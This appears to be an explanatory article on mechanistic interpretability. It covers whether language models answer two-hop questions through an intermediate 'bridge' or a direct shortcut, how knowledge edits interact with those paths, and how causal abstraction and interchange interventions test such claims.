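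No part of this model computes Texas and then uses it, and Lin and colleagues call the solution a shortcut. GPT-2-style models had similar patterns of scores, and they lost accuracy much as the one-layer model did when the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, giving each subject up to nine answers. With stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights, they were much more accurate with many relations, and their internal activity for a described bridge became more similar to their activity for the bridge itself. That looks more like a stepwise path, and it fits the grokking results, in which weight decay also favoured one.

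The evidence from large models is weaker. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several on single-hop facts, then gave them prompts that skipped the first relation, like "the novel was born in the city of". The birthplace of the novel's author became more likely, most of all on questions where the models had learned to combine the two facts. A direct link from the novel to the city could explain this, but the models might also have processed the prompt as if it were about the author and used the stepwise path.

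If large models do learn direct links this way, the SOCRATES test set wouldn't rule out every direct path by removing questions whose subject and answer appear together.

A model can also start to skip steps it once took. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained small transformers to write out routes through random networks of 1,000 nodes. The models became almost perfect, then got worse as training continued. In one type of network, accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. The models increasingly skipped nodes with few connections, most often jumping to a node three steps ahead. The researchers call this path compression and suggest it happens because nodes on the same route often appear together in the training data.

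This suggests that longer training doesn't always favour the stepwise route, but it is only an analogy for the Dallas question. These models wrote out every step, so leaving one out was an error, whereas a hidden direct path can lead to the right answer.

### One edited fact, two explanations

Knowledge editing, which changes a particular fact in a trained model, looks like a natural test for coexisting paths. Suppose a researcher edits a model so that it places Dallas in California, then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A stepwise path should now lead to "Sacramento", while a direct path would still favour "Austin".

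In each of these cases, the "Austin" logit was 5 before the edit, and the edited model says that Dallas is in California:

| What happens after the edit | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The second step uses California, and the direct path adds 2 | 2 | 3 | "Sacramento" |
| The second step uses California, and the direct path adds 3 | 3 | 2 | "Austin" |
| The second step still uses Texas, and there is no direct path | 5 | 0 | "Austin" |

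In the first case, the model has a direct path but still gives the new answer, so a successful edit doesn't rule out a direct path. In the other two, the model keeps the old answer for different reasons. A researcher could tell them apart by inserting the model's representation of California at the point where the second step reads the bridge. The answer should change to "Sacramento" if the original edit missed that point, but not if a direct path is responsible.

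The result of editing the second hop can be just as ambiguous. If the researcher changes the capital of Texas to Houston and the model still answers "Austin", it might be using a direct link from Dallas, or it might have a second copy of the original fact in its later layers that the edit did not change.

### Do old answers come from shortcuts?

Ju and colleagues edited GPT-J and LLaMA-2 7B with three methods, then asked each multi-hop question in three wordings. In 15% to 24% of all edited cases, the model got every single-hop question right but gave the old answer to at least one wording of the multi-hop question. The researchers attribute these failures to shortcuts.

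In one study, the model still gave the old answer after an edit more often when the subject and answer appeared together more frequently in Wikipedia. A direct path from the subject to the answer would explain this, but facts about famous subjects might also be harder to edit thoroughly for other reasons.

The researchers also tried to remove the shortcuts. For each question, they raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the estimated effects on the probability of the correct answer. They treated the neurons with the largest totals as shortcut neurons and set them to zero. On questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 10 times, this cut the share of cases with an old answer by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on the model and editing method. But the share with at least one correct new answer changed by only −1.2 to +2.7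 points. In LLaMA-2, where old answers became much less common, other wrong answers seem to have replaced most of them.

The name "shortcut neurons" also isn't fully justified. The method finds neurons that support the old answer on the full question, which can include neurons on the stepwise path. Removing the neurons it finds would make the old answer less common whether or not the model had a direct path.

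### The second step may still read the old bridge

There is strong evidence that many edits fail to reach the second step. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied 213 two-step questions in which an edited fact comes before an unedited one. For example, the edit might change a person's citizenship to Japanese, and the question might ask for the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of these questions correctly. Before the edits, they had answered 51% to 54% of the original versions correctly.

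In Qwen2.5-7B, the second step reads the bridge up to about layer 24 of 28. After fine-tuning, the activity there was closer to the old bridge than to the new one in 62% of the questions. Then, in one of the layers where the second step reads the bridge, Shi replaced the activity with the original model's representation of the new bridge, using fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions. Across several editing methods, accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose to 35–51% in the other two models. Inserting the old bridge or an unrelated one never gave more than 20% accuracy.

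On the questions this corrected, the edit had missed the bridge, and no direct path was strong enough to preserve the old answer. Direct paths could still explain some of the remaining failures. But edited models gave the new bridge itself, rather than the old answer, in 25% to 56% of their errors, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

Shi used this finding to design a better edit. It adds a term to the training loss:

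extra loss = ‖bridge − target‖² / ‖target‖²

Here "bridge" is the edited model's activity at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]". "Target" is the original model's activity when it processes "Japan" in a neutral sentence. A second term keeps the bridge activity unchanged for other people. With both terms, the three models answered 71%, 62% and 63% of the 213 questions correctly, more than with their original facts.

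So a direct path could have preserved Qwen2.5-7B's old answer on at most 29% of the questions after this edit. Direct paths may have been stronger before the edit, because the fine-tuning changes weights in every layer and could have weakened them too.

### Editing the whole circuit

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, traced each multi-hop question before editing the model. They compared the original prompt with one about a different subject and estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in the answer. They kept the strongest few thousand connections and trained only the weights involved in them on the new fact. These are the success rates on two-hop questions:

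| Editing method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME, which edits one MLP layer | 17.3% | 17.8% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning without a selected circuit | 39.4% | 42.0% | 12.6% |
| CaKE, which adds multi-hop training examples | 37.0% | 46.6% | 61.8% |
| Editing the traced circuit | 67.9% | 64.8% | 64.6% |

An edit's success depends on where it is made. In a separate test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, editing the traced circuit gave a success rate of 67.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 15.1% for editing the same number of random connections and 26.0% for editing only the MLPs.

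However, the tracing picks up any connection that carries the subject's influence to the answer, so it would include both a direct path and a stepwise one without separating them. The edit could work by updating the bridge, overwriting a direct link, or both.

High scores on this benchmark may not require a new bridge, either. In 241 of the 300 two-hop cases Shi tested on Qwen2.5-7B, the edited fact was the last hop, so the correct answer was the word the edit had trained the model to say. Ordinary fine-tuning already gets 81% to 89% of such questions right. If Zhao and colleagues used a similar mix of cases, the success rate on questions where the edit changes the bridge could be very different from the overall rate.

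## Is "algorithm or heuristic" a false choice?

The choice is false when applied to a whole model, or to everything a model does to answer one question. A model that gets to "Austin" both through Texas and directly from Dallas fits neither label well. But researchers can test whether a model computes a particular intermediate result and uses it on a stated set of questions. It is harder to know how far to trust those tests, because with enough freedom they can make almost any algorithm fit.

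### What calling a computation an algorithm claims

Someone who says that a model answers questions about capitals with the algorithm "find the state, then find its capital" is making three claims: that part of the model's activity represents the state, that later parts of the model use that representation to find the capital, and that the procedure works across a stated range of inputs, such as every large city in the United States. Calling the computation a heuristic is a weaker claim, because a heuristic only has to work for some inputs and needn't involve an intermediate result.

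A model can meet each of these conditions in part. It may represent the state for well-known cities but not for others, or represent it in many places but use only a few of them. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) found the second pattern in BERT, an early Google language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One step is to work out how a noun phrase in the first sentence relates to the matching phrase in the second. Small classifiers could read this relation from the model's activity at nearly every location the researchers tried, but replacing that activity changed the answer in the expected way at only a few.

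A procedure can also work for only some kinds of questions. On the SOCRATES test set, the best models usually succeeded when the bridge was a country but rarely when it was a year. The same procedure could reasonably count as an algorithm for country questions but not for year questions.

A wrong answer isn't always evidence against a stepwise algorithm. If a model places Dallas in Oklahoma and therefore answers "Oklahoma City", the stepwise algorithm explains the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) even makes the possibility of error one of its criteria for representation. The others are that part of the system carries information about the thing represented and that the system uses that information.

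### Why researchers disagree

Some researchers consider the choice false because models normally run several mechanisms at once, as Lindsey and colleagues found on almost every prompt they investigated. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised fragments of text up to compact circuits that apply a general principle, and argue that the higher mechanisms coexist with the lower ones. They consider it more useful to ask which mechanisms handle a given task, and a mistake to ask where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy.

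*In-Context Algebra* (2025) shows how several rules can cover one task. Its model completes equations using other equations in the same text. It might complete "dp =" with p because the text already contains "dp = p", or because it has recognised d as an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. To tell such rules apart, the researchers wrote five sets of problems, each testing a different rule. The model got 97% to 100% right on four sets but only 60% on the fifth, which required it to chain facts together and was the closest to a stepwise path.

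Heuristics can also combine into an exact method, as when a rough estimate and the last digit together determine a sum. A single heuristic can apply to more than one kind of text. Naganna and colleagues studied the neurons that Llama 3 8B shares across symbols, word problems and code. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94% to 100% of these neurons matched some type of heuristic in all three formats.

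Other researchers keep the distinction because it helps predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. A model that uses a general procedure to check whether a price lies between two others should still succeed when the prices are in lira instead of dollars. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They started from intermediate results that the model uses on ordinary questions. For each new question, they took the activity that should represent such a result and copied it into the model's runs on questions it had already answered correctly. The more reliably the outputs changed as they would if the model were using the general procedure, the more likely the researchers thought it was that the model had answered the new question correctly.

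Changing the currency lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the method scored the right one higher 86% of the time, compared with only 63% for the model's own confidence. The method beat the others compared in 8 of 10 tests with altered inputs. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it did slightly worse than the model's confidence, probably because questions about law and algebra have little in common except their format.

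These results support the distinction between algorithm and heuristic, but it applies to each question rather than to the model as a whole. The method is useful because one model uses the algorithm on some questions and not on others. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that the bridge was usually either near the top of the ranking or far from it, which suggests that a model handles many questions mainly one way.

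The answer may also depend on the level of description. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a hand-built network that, like the one in the transcoder experiment, checks whether the numbers in each of two pairs differ. For each pair, one neuron is active only if the first number is larger, and another only if the second is. Each neuron alone is a heuristic for whether the numbers differ, since it misses every difference in the other direction. Together, the two neurons represent exactly whether the numbers are the same. It is therefore correct to describe the network either as a set of heuristics, at the level of single neurons, or as an algorithm, at the level of pairs of neurons.

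The neurons for ranges and last digits in addition might be related to an algorithm in the same way. But not every high-level description is acceptable. Researchers can test a claim about pairs of neurons by changing those pairs and checking whether the effects match what the claim implies.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its intermediate results

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. They then match its intermediate variables to parts of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

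Geiger, Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the first two and then the third, so for 1, 2 and 3 it computes 3 and then 6. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher runs it on 4, 5 and 6, and copies the activity that supposedly represents 4 + 5 into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the activity does represent that sum, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If it represents only the first number, the output will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it represents the sum of all three, the output will be 15.

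Researchers also call this kind of activation patching an interchange intervention. The input that receives the activity is the base, here 1, 2 and 3, and the input that supplies it is the source. The formula for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is:

IIA = pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all (base, source) pairs tested

The score counts pairs of inputs, which makes a large difference when an algorithm fits only some of them.

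Networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the network's activity that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible. The choice of alignment is then part of the claim that the network implements the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

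### Combining several causal models

An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm is exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others, or that it is a misleading description of all of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap worked. They tested a million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, and one failed swap between two examples kept them out of the same set.

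Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider that too rigid. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, they divide the inputs among several causal models and let the researcher choose how many failed swaps to accept.

They first trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, until it got all 1,000 possible sums right. They then tested seven causal models at each layer. The intermediate variable is one of the three numbers in three models, the sum of two numbers in another three, and the complete sum in the last. This last model is trivial because it describes only that the network gets from the numbers to the answer. It fits perfectly at every layer but doesn't explain how the network adds.

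Up to layer 4, the network represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it represented only their sum. In the layers between, none of the non-trivial models fitted perfectly, although the one that starts by adding the first two numbers fitted better than those that start with another pair. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a given layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

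A combined model uses different causal models for different inputs. In one illustration from Pîslar and colleagues, it starts by adding the first two numbers if the first number is 3 or less, starts with the last two if it is 4 to 6, and otherwise goes straight to the complete sum. In the experiments, the results of the swaps determined which model each input went to. The method gives each causal model as many inputs as it can while keeping faithfulness, the share of successful swaps among those inputs, at or above a chosen level. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

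On the addition task at layer 7, combined models explained more inputs than single ones at faithfulness levels of 90% to 100%. The difference was also clear on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (A or not B)". When every swap had to succeed, two of the combinations covered 75% and 88% of the 64 possible inputs, while the single causal models in them covered at most half. At a faithfulness of 80%, every model covered all 64 inputs. This may be partly because the answer can only be true or false, so a swap can easily succeed by luck.

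A combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member, because the method first picks the causal model that covers the most inputs and then adds others to cover what is left. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative than the fact that combinations do at least as well as single models. The method assigns inputs after seeing which swaps work, so it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which causal model applies to a new input.

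### Scoring 100 questions

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 two-hop questions, each about the capital of a different country. It answers 60 of them by first identifying the country and then finding its capital, and the other 40 by a direct path that never represents the country.

There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to choose a base and a different source. The stepwise model predicts that each swap will change the answer to the capital of the source's country. This prediction holds only when both questions follow the bridge, because otherwise the source has no country to copy or the base doesn't use it. It therefore holds for 60 × 59 = 3,540 swaps, which gives the stepwise model an IIA of 36%, even though it correctly describes 60% of the questions.

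If the model instead represents the country on all 100 questions but doesn't use it on 40, any question can serve as the source, so 60 × 99 = 5,940 swaps succeed and the IIA is 60%. In both cases the model uses the country to answer the same 60 questions.

Now take the first case again and combine the stepwise model with the trivial one. If the stepwise model gets the 60 questions that follow the bridge and the trivial model gets the other 40, every swap within each group succeeds. The combined model has a faithfulness of 100% and a strength of 60%. A researcher can increase the strength by giving the stepwise model some questions that don't fit it:

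| Questions given to the stepwise model | Successful swaps among them | Faithfulness | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 3,540 of 3,540 | 100% | 60% |
| 63 | 3,540 of 3,906 | 91% | 63% |
| 67 | 3,540 of 4,422 | 80% | 67% |
| 100 | 3,540 of 9,900 | 36% | 100% |

Accepting a faithfulness of 80% is not worthwhile here because the questions divide so sharply. It extends the stepwise explanation to only seven more questions, and the explanation is wrong for all of them.

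### A switch cannot describe a mixture

A combined model assigns one mechanism to each question, so it can describe a language model that uses different mechanisms for different questions, but not one that uses two paths on the same question.

In the simple version of the Dallas example, the direct path adds 2 to the "Austin" logit and the stepwise path adds 3. Replacing Texas with California changes the answer to "Sacramento", as the stepwise model predicts. If all 100 questions worked like this, the stepwise model would have an IIA of 100%, and the score would not reflect the direct path at all.

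If the direct path adds 3 and the stepwise path adds 2, the same swap leaves "Austin" ahead by 3 to 2. Every swap now fails, and the method assigns all 100 questions to the trivial model. The stepwise path's share of the logit falls only from 60% to 40%, but its IIA falls from 100% to 0%.

Causal abstraction itself doesn't require this all-or-nothing treatment. A variable in a causal model can depend on both the bridge and the original input, so a researcher could propose that:

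logit of a capital = contribution from the city + contribution from the state

To test this, Pîslar and colleagues would have to compare the logits after each swap, not only the final answers. The theory allows this, since it includes approximate versions that use other measures of similarity. But they counted only whether the outputs matched, and none of their causal models adds two routes to the same answer.

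### Does every algorithm fit every network?

A more basic objection is that interchange interventions depend on how researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's activity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some activity in each layer can produce each possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

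A model with only a direct path could pass a test for the stepwise path if the test interprets the model's activity through a complicated enough map. Suppose the activity distinguishes Dallas from Oakland but doesn't represent any state. The map can relabel the Dallas activity as "Texas + Dallas" and the Oakland activity as "California + Oakland". Swapping the states then produces "California + Dallas". This combination never occurs naturally, so the map can translate it back into any unused activity, including one that makes the model answer "Sacramento". The swap succeeds only because the map contains the link between California and Sacramento.

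The researchers found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested an algorithm that completes sentences like the one about Mary and John by first working out the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, this algorithm fitted Pythia models almost perfectly even when they had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

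Linear maps may miss a variable that the network represents non-linearly, but if researchers allow any map, a successful test means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues have no general solution, and recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network represents the relevant information linearly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that on a loose enough definition, physical systems implement computations that nobody would normally attribute to them. They say that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that passes the test, because the swaps control its output. But this may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map that doesn't reflect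 how the network works is unlikely to do that.

The experiments with names support this reply. A flexible map failed when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. Similarly, the map that relabels Dallas and Oakland does not cover Savannah. Researchers could therefore learn an alignment from cities in 30 states and test it on cities in the other 20.

The two sides also disagree about how much linear maps are likely to miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Both claims could be true, because a network can encode a concept without using it to produce its output.

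The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues later found, such as the apparent carry in Llama 3.1 8B, came from linear maps and worked on held-out prompts, so linear maps and new inputs aren't enough to rule out such features. They suggest moving the model's activity to many points in the two dimensions involved and recording how the output changes. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, the singular prompts already lie in the region that produces "is" and the plural ones in the region that produces "are". The additions with and without a carry instead lay together in a region where the answer didn't change, and only the swaps pushed them into regions where it rose or fell by 10.

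### Questions that could replace the choice

A claim that a model "uses an algorithm" can be tested once it specifies an intermediate result, the part of the model that represents that result, and the inputs the claim covers. Researchers can then replace the intermediate result, measure the share of those inputs on which the answer changes as predicted, and check whether this holds for inputs that were not used to find the result.

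The remaining questions concern a single input. How much does each path add to the answer's logit, compared with a stated baseline? Are the contributions additive, or does one path change the effect of the other? Would either path produce the answer alone?

What someone needs to know about the two paths depends on their purpose. Someone who edits a model so that it places Dallas in California needs to know whether the direct path is strong enough to keep "Austin" as the answer. Someone who wants to use the model on newly founded towns, which no direct path could cover, needs to know whether the stepwise path works on its own.
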